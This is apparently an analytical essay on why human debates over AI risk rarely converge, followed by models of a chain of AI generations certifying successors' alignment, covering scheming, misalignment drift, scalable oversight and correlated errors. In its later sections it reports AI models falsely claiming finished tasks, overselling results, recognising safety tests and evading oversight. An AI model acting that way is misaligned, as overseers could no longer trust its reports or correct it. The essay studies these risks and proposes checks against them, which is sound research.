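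Christiano measured in bits how much credibility each man stood to gain. Yudkowsky would gain log₂(0.16 / 0.08) = 1 bit if an AI won gold, and Christiano would gain log₂(0.92 / 0.84), or about an eighth of a bit, if none did. Someone who had trusted them equally would then favour Yudkowsky by 2 to 1 after a gold medal, or Christiano by about 1.1 to 1 without one. A reader thought even 2 to 1 was far too large a change, since neither man had put much effort into the question, and Christiano basically agreed.

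He also wrote in advance that a gold medal might lead him to raise his estimate of the chance of economically transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, and of a sudden takeoff from 30% to 50%. But he thought the bet mostly tested his intuition about automated theorem proving, a field he had never worked in. He thought it would provide little evidence about the nature of intelligence or about whether progress is smooth in fields where many people are competing. He thought many other questions would bear on those issues, but the two couldn't find one on which their predictions differed.

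In July 2025, Google DeepMind and OpenAI announced gold-level results. Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025) reports that the organisers certified Google's result, while OpenAI tested its model on the contest problems without entering. OpenAI's model solved five of the six problems and produced no answer to the sixth. Christiano had said that gold without the hardest problem would shift his view in the same direction, but by less. He confirmed that the gold prediction had come true, according to a comment under his post. Another commenter wrote that by then they had "lost track of what the actual generating models of this disagreement were".

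People also disagreed about how surprising the result was. Before the contest, Christiano wrote on Manifold's prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* that public AI progress in mathematics was near the 90th percentile of what he had expected. He had thought a language model was very unlikely to be able to solve the hard combinatorics problems that need an improvised approach. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* argued in August 2025 that earlier systems could already solve problems about as hard as the five solved that year. In the discussion of *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*, one reader thought the result had obviously been coming. Another replied that the market probability was only about 40% just before the announcement.

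The result doesn't settle the dispute about takeoff. AI systems had reached the silver-medal standard a year earlier, so people who expect smooth progress can see gold as the next step in a fast trend, while those who expect sudden jumps can point out that Christiano had given it a one-in-twelve chance. Yudkowsky made the better forecast, but the two had agreed on very little about what the result would imply.

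### A tournament with rewards for persuasion

One bet between two people is weak evidence. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, involved 169 people. Some were specialists in AI or other threats to humanity, and others were "superforecasters", people with unusually good records in forecasting contests. They discussed these threats for four months, with incentives to share their most persuasive arguments.

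Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that AI experts and superforecasters did not materially change each other's views. The median expert ended up with a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster with 0.38%. The two groups often agreed about AI in the near future, so correcting each other's short-term predictions wouldn't have brought them together.

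Some of those predictions can now be checked. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the first 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. On another question about the Mathematical Olympiad, superforecasters had given the 2025 gold result a probability of 2.3%, and experts 8.6%, almost the same as Christiano's estimate. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

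This slightly favours the experts. Four measures of AI progress are likely to rise together, so they are weaker evidence than four independent measures would be, and the two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions, which also covered energy and weapons. Most importantly, the people who made better short-term forecasts didn't tend to give either higher or lower estimates of long-term risk. A judge would therefore have learned almost nothing from the two sides' records about whom to believe about 2100.

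The same thing happened with forecasts for 2025. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, who has argued that human-level AI is decades away, disagree about as much as Yudkowsky and Christiano did. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted 2025's progress about as well as people who expected it later.

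### Eight weeks of looking for the crux

Critics of the tournament reasonably objected that the superforecasters might never have properly engaged with the arguments for AI risk, or that the experts might not have included people who could explain them well. The institute therefore ran a smaller project in April and May 2023. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes it in detail.

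The project was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree and what evidence would change their minds. Eleven "sceptics", nine of them superforecasters, had each put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1%. Eleven "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers or generalists who knew the subject well. The sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the project and the concerned group 31. They argued on a forum, and every two weeks each person had a call with someone from the other group in which they summarised each other's views. Moderators attended most of the calls and stepped in when discussions became combative.

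Everyone estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which civilisation never recovers.

| Group | Median before | Median after | Mean before | Mean after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% |

The concerned group's apparent move of a fifth of the way towards the sceptics overstates the debate's effect. Six of its members lowered their estimates, and three of those said this was because governments and the public had started taking AI more seriously after the release of GPT-4. Only one mentioned something like a sceptic's argument, a better understanding of how often other species had died out after humans appeared. Five sceptics raised their estimates, four lowered them, and one corrected a typing error.

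The participants and staff also came up with about 250 possible cruxes, mostly questions that events would answer by 2030. They made quick forecasts on 33 of them and more careful ones on the most promising. For each, they estimated how likely the event was and how dangerous AI would be if it happened. Rosenberg and colleagues give an example of what counted as a good question. Someone with a 25% estimate thinks that a certain event has a 20% chance of happening, and that their estimate would fall to 6.2% if it did and rise to 29.7% if it didn't:

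0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% ≈ 25%

By the project's measure, a question like this is roughly 5–10% as informative as learning whether AI actually causes a catastrophe.

One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The answer would be expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents' estimates from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points, about 5%.

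The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a search for questions whose answers would bring concerned people and sceptics closer to agreement. The best one closed a twentieth of the gap. The paper suggests that this may be normal, because people who shared a really good crux would already disagree less. That isn't quite right, because they could still disagree about how the crux will turn out. Suppose both sides agreed that the risk is 40% if AIs fail some test in 2030 and zero if they pass. A concerned person who expects failure with 50% probability would put the risk at 20%, and a sceptic who expects it with 0.25% probability would put it at 0.1%. They would disagree enormously until the test, but its result would bring them to the same estimate.

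One reason the team offers is that much can happen between 2030 and 2100. Another is that people may picture different things when they read the same question. If the question is about an AI resisting shutdown, someone worried about AI may imagine it holding off a powerful government, while a sceptic imagines a harmless incident that technically counts. Finally, the groups were uncertain about different things. The concerned participants' best cruxes were mostly about progress in alignment research, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and AIs visibly seeking power, so settling one group's questions would often not change the other's views.

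The debate showed some agreement between the groups. Both thought it about 90% likely that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant areas. They also gave similar chances (30% for the sceptics and 40% for the concerned) that AI would severely harm humanity within the next thousand years. But the median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median sceptic expected this by 2450.

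### Why didn't they agree?

Misunderstanding probably explains only a little of the disagreement. In a survey at the end, each group listed the other's best arguments, and the lists mostly matched what the other side had written. However, a reader of the results noticed that the sceptics' summary left out the concerned group's argument that avoiding extinction would require many things to go right. The sceptics had made the opposite argument, that extinction would require many things to go wrong. People's starting assumptions may matter here, because either argument sounds convincing to someone who already regards its conclusion as the normal outcome.

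Rosenberg and colleagues found that sceptics tended to assume that the world usually changes slowly, while concerned participants began with the observation that more intelligent species have often wiped out less intelligent ones. Both generalisations are true, but people have little evidence about which one applies to AI. Under a theorem by Robert Aumann, discussed in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, rational people can't disagree if they begin with the same beliefs, know each other's conclusions and know that they are all rational. These groups apparently began with different beliefs, so the theorem doesn't apply to them, and they could disagree even if everyone were perfectly rational.

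People can normally overcome different starting points by collecting evidence, but here there was little to collect. Christiano and Yudkowsky found one near-term prediction on which they clearly differed, and it had little to do with the reasons for their disagreement. The sceptics said that demonstrations of dangerous AI would change their minds more than theoretical arguments would, but few existed in early 2023.

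Some of the reasons may also have been hard to put into words. One of the most informative cruxes for each group was whether their own peers would change their minds by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues think it more likely that people would take such a change as a sign that their peers had learned something surprising, though it could also be conformity. This suggests that participants relied partly on other people's judgement, which an opponent can't refute by attacking a premise.

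Karger and colleagues suspect that participants were looking for confirmation of what they already believed, which would make the results less puzzling than if they had been carefully weighing evidence. Participants may have felt freer to do this because nobody will check a forecast about 2100 for decades. In support, they found that people strongly worried about AI made especially extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones. However, someone who sincerely expects AI to become dangerous only once it is much more capable would forecast the same way. The tournament also rewarded people for persuading others but not for being persuaded, so it couldn't show whether an incentive to concede would have helped them agree.

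A third party might have pushed these debates towards a conclusion, but none had a judge whose verdict had any consequences. The moderators were there to keep the discussion productive.

Debates in other sciences suggest that AI isn't a special case. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had worked with their opponents. About 34% reported that someone had changed their beliefs, 24% that nobody had, and 41% that it was complicated. One described learning when their own intuition held and when their collaborator's did. Opponents in an adversarial collaboration usually design an experiment together, but the two sides of the AI debate could not do that for questions about 2100. Their disagreement probably lasted mainly because evidence was scarce and they started from different assumptions, and more hours of argument would not have fixed either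 problem.

### How would AI debaters be different?

Two AI debaters are often copies of one model, so they don't bring different life experience or reputations. Either can abandon a position without embarrassment, and training can reward it for doing so. This removes some of the obstacles to agreement that human debaters face, but the judge still has their own assumptions.

AI debaters could also generate and compare many thousands of cruxes, including combinations of events. The 2023 project tested only 33, and Rosenberg and colleagues didn't ask about combinations. The AIs could also check whether the judges interpreted a question the same way. I expect this would produce better cruxes, since nobody has shown that the best ones were among those 33.

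Training to find flaws helps most when an argument has a flaw that people can recognise. Some stubborn beliefs rest on factual mistakes. According to *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, conversations with an AI that offered evidence tailored to each person lowered belief in conspiracy theories substantially and durably. But the sceptics in the 2023 project had already heard the other side's facts. They lacked knowledge of how future AIs will behave, which a debater can't supply by being patient or clever.

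People might also concede to an AI more easily than to a person. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, people who believed their opponent was an AI had 37% higher odds (95% confidence interval 3% to 83%) of moving towards its position than those who believed it was human. The researchers couldn't tell whether the belief caused the change or the other way round. If the effect is real, it would help an AI whether its argument was good or bad.

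### Convincing an opponent and informing an audience

An AI debate can succeed even if neither debater gives in, because only the judge has to reach the right answer. In court, the prosecution doesn't have to persuade the defence. Agreement between the human debaters is therefore a harder test than AI debate has to pass. The participants also had strong opinions, and the 2023 project chose its participants because they disagreed.

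Little is known about how these debates affected their readers. Thousands of people read the 2008 and 2021 exchanges, but there seems to be no record of what a sample of them believed before and after, so nobody can say whether undecided readers moved towards the truth, towards the better writer's position, or not at all. The experiments with unfamiliar science questions did measure changes in belief, and found that debate corrected some people's false beliefs, but they only used questions with known answers.

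One reader of the 2023 results argued that if a long, complicated argument about the future can't persuade smart people with good forecasting records, others should take this as a strong sign that it isn't good enough, because such arguments are usually wrong. The reader added that AI safety researchers have more reason to be biased, because their work is among the most important in history if they are right. This argument is a fair reason to be careful, but the later results weaken it. The same kind of forecasters underestimated AI progress more than the experts did, and short-term accuracy did not favour either view of long-term risk.

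An audience can also learn which parts of a dispute to ignore. Karger said in the 80,000 Hours interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that people debating policy on these risks rarely state their starting beliefs, and that the tournament was meant to make those beliefs explicit. A research director who read the 2023 report would find that the two groups hardly differ on whether very capable AI will arrive this century, and that both would take tests for dangerous abilities seriously. That agreement is a good reason to fund such tests, but the director still wouldn't know whether to plan for a risk of 0.12% or 20%.

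## What happens when each AI generation certifies the next?

A company would have to estimate the risk again for each new model. If AIs did most of its alignment research, much of the evidence would come from the previous model. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* describes this plan as a chain. The first AI, Agent 0, must not be scheming, which means pursuing a hidden objective. Many copies of Agent 0 work with human researchers on methods for aligning a more capable successor, Agent 1. Together they write Agent 1's overall safety assessment. If the risk of scheming looks low enough, the company deploys Agent 1, which then helps to assess Agent 2, and so on up to superintelligence.

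People do less at each step. At first they choose the research directions and put the assessment together themselves, perhaps partly by surveying staff. Later, the agents invent new ways to measure alignment and write more of the assessment, which may rely on concepts unfamiliar to people. By then, people act like a funding body reviewing the results of a grant.

If Agent 1 is going to help assess Agent 2, its own assessment also has to show that people can judge Agent 1's research well enough to get an accurate answer. An AI with no hidden aims could fail this requirement just by being too convincing when it is wrong.

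### How an error gets through without scheming

The chain of certification could fail because a scheming agent sabotages the research, or because nobody finds a method that works, in which case the company would at least know it had failed. The institute's researchers focus on a third possibility, that the company makes a serious mistake but believes it has succeeded.

Suppose Agent 3 designs an honesty test that counts how often a model admits its mistakes, and human reviewers find the test sensible. The company trains Agent 4 to score well on it. Agent 4 learns to admit many small mistakes but never learns to notice subtle ones, which the test can't detect. Agent 4 then uses the same test to help assess Agent 5. Every later result that relies on the test inherits its flaw, even though nobody has lied. People still design most such measures, but the institute's researchers expect measures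 designed by AIs to contain more flaws that are hard to spot.

At every step, people may find AI mistakes harder to catch than human ones, partly because AIs are trained on reviewers' approval. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026) describes current models that oversell their results, leave out problems and stop early while claiming to have finished, mostly on larger and harder tasks. The institute's researchers cite a test in which GPT-5.5 falsely reported completing impossible coding tasks in 29% of attempts. People can catch most of these errors fairly easily now, but further training on approval could make them harder to spot.

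AIs may also make mistakes that reviewers wouldn't think to check for. Reviewers can at least see a revealing file name, like the one in the earlier example, but models can sometimes tell who wrote a text from clues that people don't notice. An AI might therefore recognize a safety test as a test because another AI wrote it.

The problem gets worse because AIs can write far more papers than people can read. People have less time for each paper, and there are more ways for papers to share a doubtful assumption, as in the earlier calculation. Copies of one model may also repeat the same mistake, and people may be unable to follow some arguments about aligning superintelligence.

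### Two simple models of the chain

Both of the following models are illustrations, with made-up numbers. In the first, each assessment has an independent 5% chance of containing a serious error that nobody detects. The chance that ten assessments in a row are all sound is

0.95^10 ≈ 0.60

To raise this to 90%, the company would have to reduce the chance of an error at each step to about 1%.

If the errors aren't independent, the chance could be anywhere from 50% to 95%. This model also treats every serious error as final, although later generations might repair it or make it worse.

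The second model allows for that. Let m(n) be the amount of misalignment in generation n, on an arbitrary scale:

m(n+1) = a × m(n) + e

Here *e* is the new misalignment that appears in each generation, for example from training for new abilities. Each generation also inherits its predecessor's misalignment multiplied by *a*. If *a* is 0.5, it inherits half as much misalignment as its predecessor had, and if *a* is 1.2, it inherits a fifth more. The table starts from zero misalignment and sets *e* to 0.1.

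| *a* | After 1 step | After 5 steps | After 10 steps | After 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.41 | 0.65 | 0.88 |
| 1.0 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 1.2 | 0.10 | 0.74 | 2.60 | 18.67 |

If *a* is below one, misalignment settles at *e* / (1 − *a*), which is 0.2 in the first row. If *a* is above one, misalignment keeps growing, however small *e* is. Being more careful at each step lowers *e*, but in a long chain, whether *a* is below or above one matters more.

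### Why each generation might correct the last

Christiano's *Corrigibility* (2017) gives the main argument for expecting *a* to be below one. Christiano calls an AI corrigible if it helps people find out whether they built the right AI, correct their mistakes and stay in control. Most agents would want successors that share their preferences, so an agent with a slightly distorted idea of what people want would pass the distortion on. A corrigible agent would instead want successors that share people's preferences, and even if it understands those preferences imperfectly, it can tell that people would want the next AI to understand them better.

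Christiano compares this to walking along the bottom of a ravine instead of along a balance beam, because small mistakes don't lead to a fall. An AI can start there without a detailed understanding of human values, but it has to predict that people want it to turn off when they press the off button and don't want it to lie to them. More capable AIs should predict such things more reliably, so *a* might even decrease over time.

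Christiano also acknowledged that some small changes to an AI could still take it out of the ravine, and that an AI that learned corrigibility in training might not apply it reliably. He also noted that an AI that accepts correction only because it shares people's long-term goals could become their opponent if its goals differed slightly from theirs.

In the second model, this would mean that *a* is below one only while misalignment is small. Suppose AIs stop helping people correct them once misalignment reaches 0.5. Misalignment never reaches that level if *a* is 0.5, but it does in the seventh generation if *a* is 0.9.

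Christiano's argument is about what an AI wants, but the error in the honesty test came from something Agent 4 didn't know. A corrigible Agent 4 would replace the test if someone pointed out the flaw, but someone would first have to find it.

### Do smaller steps help?

Agent N is more likely to understand its successor if the successor is only slightly more capable. A commenter on *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* (2026), a note by Charlie Griffin of the UK AI Security Institute, found it reassuring that AI progress has been rapid but continuous, with smaller gaps between models as companies release them more often. But smaller steps also require more assessments, each of which could go wrong.

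Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, worked out when the extra steps are worth it. They treat each step as a game between an overseer and a more capable AI that tries to evade oversight, and they rate both players as in chess. A player with a 400-point lead has 10 to 1 odds of winning:

chance that the overseer wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((other AI's rating − overseer's rating) / 400))

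If the overseer wins, the AI it oversaw becomes the next overseer. The overseers have to win every game, so the chance of success is the product of the chances at each step.

The table below shows this formula's results for an AI 800 points more capable than the first overseer, assuming that ability improves overseeing and evading equally. Each row uses a different value for the lead an overseer would have over an equally capable AI.

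| Overseer's lead at equal ability | 1 step | 2 steps | 4 steps | 8 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 1.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% | 0.03% |
| 400 points | 9% | 25% | 33% | 27% |
| 800 points | 50% | 83% | 88% | 87% |

Small steps between generations help a lot if overseeing is easier than evading oversight, although too many steps eventually do harm. If overseeing is no easier, small steps make success less likely. The overseer's advantage in this model is much like Leike's principle that evaluation is easier than generation, so small steps can exploit that advantage but can't replace it. Engels and colleagues also warn that real steps may depend on one another in ways that increase or reduce errors.

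### Conditions for passing the buck

In 2025 the AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer proposed comparing the AIs with the people they would replace, instead of asking whether they are safe in absolute terms. Clymer says a company has "passed the buck" when AIs do most of the research and human oversight no longer makes much difference to safety. This would be an improvement under two conditions:

1. The AIs are more capable than the people they replace in every way that matters for the task. A company could test this by leaving recent safety research out of an AI's training data and checking whether the AI can rediscover the results.
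2. The AIs are more trustworthy than those people. They have to be about as safe as they appear in tests, and stay that way until the task is finished.

Clymer expects trustworthiness to be harder to verify than capability. For a chain of generations, the argument is inductive. If one generation is as good as people at keeping AIs safe, it should be able to produce another that is just as good, and so on. Clymer compares alignment to a ball in a bowl, which rolls back to the middle after a small push. This corresponds to *a* being below one in the second model. Clymer doesn't claim to know that alignment behaves like this, but thinks capable AIs could find out at least as well as people could.

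The induction also requires that the agents don't all go wrong together. In Clymer's example, a piece of philosophy changes the values of every copy of a model, whereas a human overseer might have noticed the change and stopped it. The agents' failures should therefore be no more correlated with one another than with human failures. Even then, the argument shows only that AIs would do no worse than people. If people would also have approved Agent 3's honesty test, replacing them with AIs adds no risk by this standard, even though the test is wrong.

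### Why errors might grow instead

Current models' errors don't seem close to independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often, as did more accurate models, even those from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel and colleagues, 2025) also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models improve. AI checks may therefore become less independent as people come to need them more.

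Kim and colleagues then used some models to judge the others. Judges overrated models less accurate than themselves because they accepted wrong answers they would also have given, and underrated more accurate models because they rejected right answers to questions they had got wrong. In the chain, Agent N judges a more capable successor, so it may approve mistakes they both make and object where the successor has improved.

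A critic could make this worse if the same flawed process trained both the critic and the author. Suppose human reviewers reward confident summaries of weak evidence. Agent N will learn to write such summaries, and a critic trained on those reviewers' verdicts will learn not to object to them. If the company then trains Agent N+1 partly on the critic's verdicts, Agent N+1 may oversell its results even more, in which case *a* would be above one for this fault.

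In most fields, failures would eventually expose the problem. In Griffin's example, developers train an AI to make money, and could reward it for the value of a pretend trading account, then a real one, then a whole company. The feedback becomes more direct and the risks larger, but an irresponsible developer could survive some failures and learn from them. Nobody could learn from a misaligned superintelligence in this way. AIs may therefore improve faster at building successors than at aligning them, until one can build a successor it can't align.

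Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal, in *Will AI systems drift into misalignment* (2025), examined what happens when developers keep correcting AIs with the same unreliable tests. Corrections remove the misalignment that the tests detect, so what remains becomes increasingly hard to find. The researchers simulated a population of 10,000 agents, each with its own chance of becoming misaligned. Misalignment spread surprisingly slowly, because the tests removed the agents that changed fastest. It spread further when fewer of the original agents were very stable.

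In another of their simulations, a detector triggered a correction whenever it found misalignment, and each correction made the detector a little less reliable. Misalignment eventually took over unless weakening the detector carried a penalty. Such a penalty could exist in practice if the AI used the same internal information for its ordinary work.

Clymer and colleagues ran a quick experiment on real models, with mixed results. One model hardly changed with further training, while another became more misaligned and then less. Their case for drift also relies on a version of the counting argument. They guess that drift either won't happen or won't be a problem in practice, but they consider it a real possibility.

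Optimists and pessimists about *a* may partly be thinking of different faults. If people can measure a fault, each generation can work on reducing it, as Claude Sonnet 5 did when it chose training data for an early version of Opus 4.8. But nobody is deliberately reducing a fault that no test detects. Suppose that 90% of the new misalignment in each generation is measurable, with *a* = 0.5, and 10% is hidden, with *a* = 1.2. After ten steps, the measurable part has settled at 0.18 and the hidden part has reached 0.26. After 20 steps, the hidden part is about 1.9, but the company's tests would still show 0.18.

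### What does debate add within one model family?

A debate between two copies of a model should help with flaws that the model can recognise but wouldn't otherwise mention, such as a missing control group. It helps much less with flaws that neither copy can see. If the human judge uses a third copy to summarise the arguments, that copy may miss the same flaws.

In the earlier example, each step had a 5% chance of an undetected error. Of that, 3 percentage points could come from flaws a copy could find and 2 from flaws that every copy misses. If debate catches 80% of the first kind, the chance of an undetected error at each step falls to 2.6%, and the chance of getting through ten steps without one rises from 60% to 77%. Even if debate caught every flaw that a copy could find, the ten-step chance would reach only 82%.

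Experimental evidence also suggests that copies of a model add little information. *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026) tested debate among copies of one model on six benchmarks for judging whether sources support a claim. Debate improved the results on some benchmarks and worsened them on others. The second round produced little that was new, and giving the copies different personas did not stop them from making similar mistakes. The study concludes that debate mostly adjusted judgements the copies had already made.

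An AI judge may also favour a debater that shares its underlying model, according to earlier work cited in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026). This bias matters less when both debaters are copies of the judge, but it could undermine a debate between a copy of the judge and an outside critic. People may be better judges as long as they can follow the arguments, since in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, they gained more from debate than most AI judges did.

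### Checks from outside the chain

The obvious outside check is a critic from another developer. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts that Claude Opus 4.6 had apparently written. Two reviews by the same model found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by another developer's model found 56.7%. However, two reviews by the strongest outside model were not significantly worse than the mixed pair, so the outside model may have helped because it was a better reviewer, not because it was different. A cheaper outside model was no better than the original.

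A company should therefore choose an outside critic that is both different from its own model and good at finding errors. This could be hard if the company's model is far ahead of everyone else's. An outside model may also have learned the same mistakes from similar data, as Kim and colleagues' results suggest.

*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* proposes hiding errors in research papers and measuring how many of them reviewers find with AI help. This would give the company an estimate of how much its reviews miss, though real errors may be harder to find than planted ones. Another proposal would have an AI condense what it has learned from a large body of research into a few new studies. A separate AI would try to predict the original conclusions from those studies alone, which would show how much information they had kept. This second AI should come from another model family,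 since a copy of the first might fill the gaps with the same assumptions. Human experts could then check a few studies thoroughly instead of skimming thousands.

Tests can also provide an outside check if the research agents neither designed them nor trained against them. People could write new tests for each generation and keep them secret until the agents had finished their assessment. If the tests then revealed problems that the agents had rated unlikely, the company would have evidence against both the new model and the process used to assess it.

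A company could also try to measure *a* for particular faults. It could train a small model to flatter users in 20% of test conversations, then have that model help align a successor. An otherwise identical model without the fault would help align a second successor for comparison. If the successors flattered users in 12% and 4% of conversations respectively, *a* would be (12 − 4) / 20 = 0.4, so most of the planted fault would have disappeared. Repeating this with larger models would show whether *a* rises or falls with ability. The method would work only for faults that people know how to plant and measure, and *a* could still be different for hidden faults.

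These checks can break the chain of certifications only if a bad result stops the company from deploying the new agent. The company would have to decide before each assessment which results would stop deployment, because afterwards it would have a finished model and a persuasive report that the model is safe.
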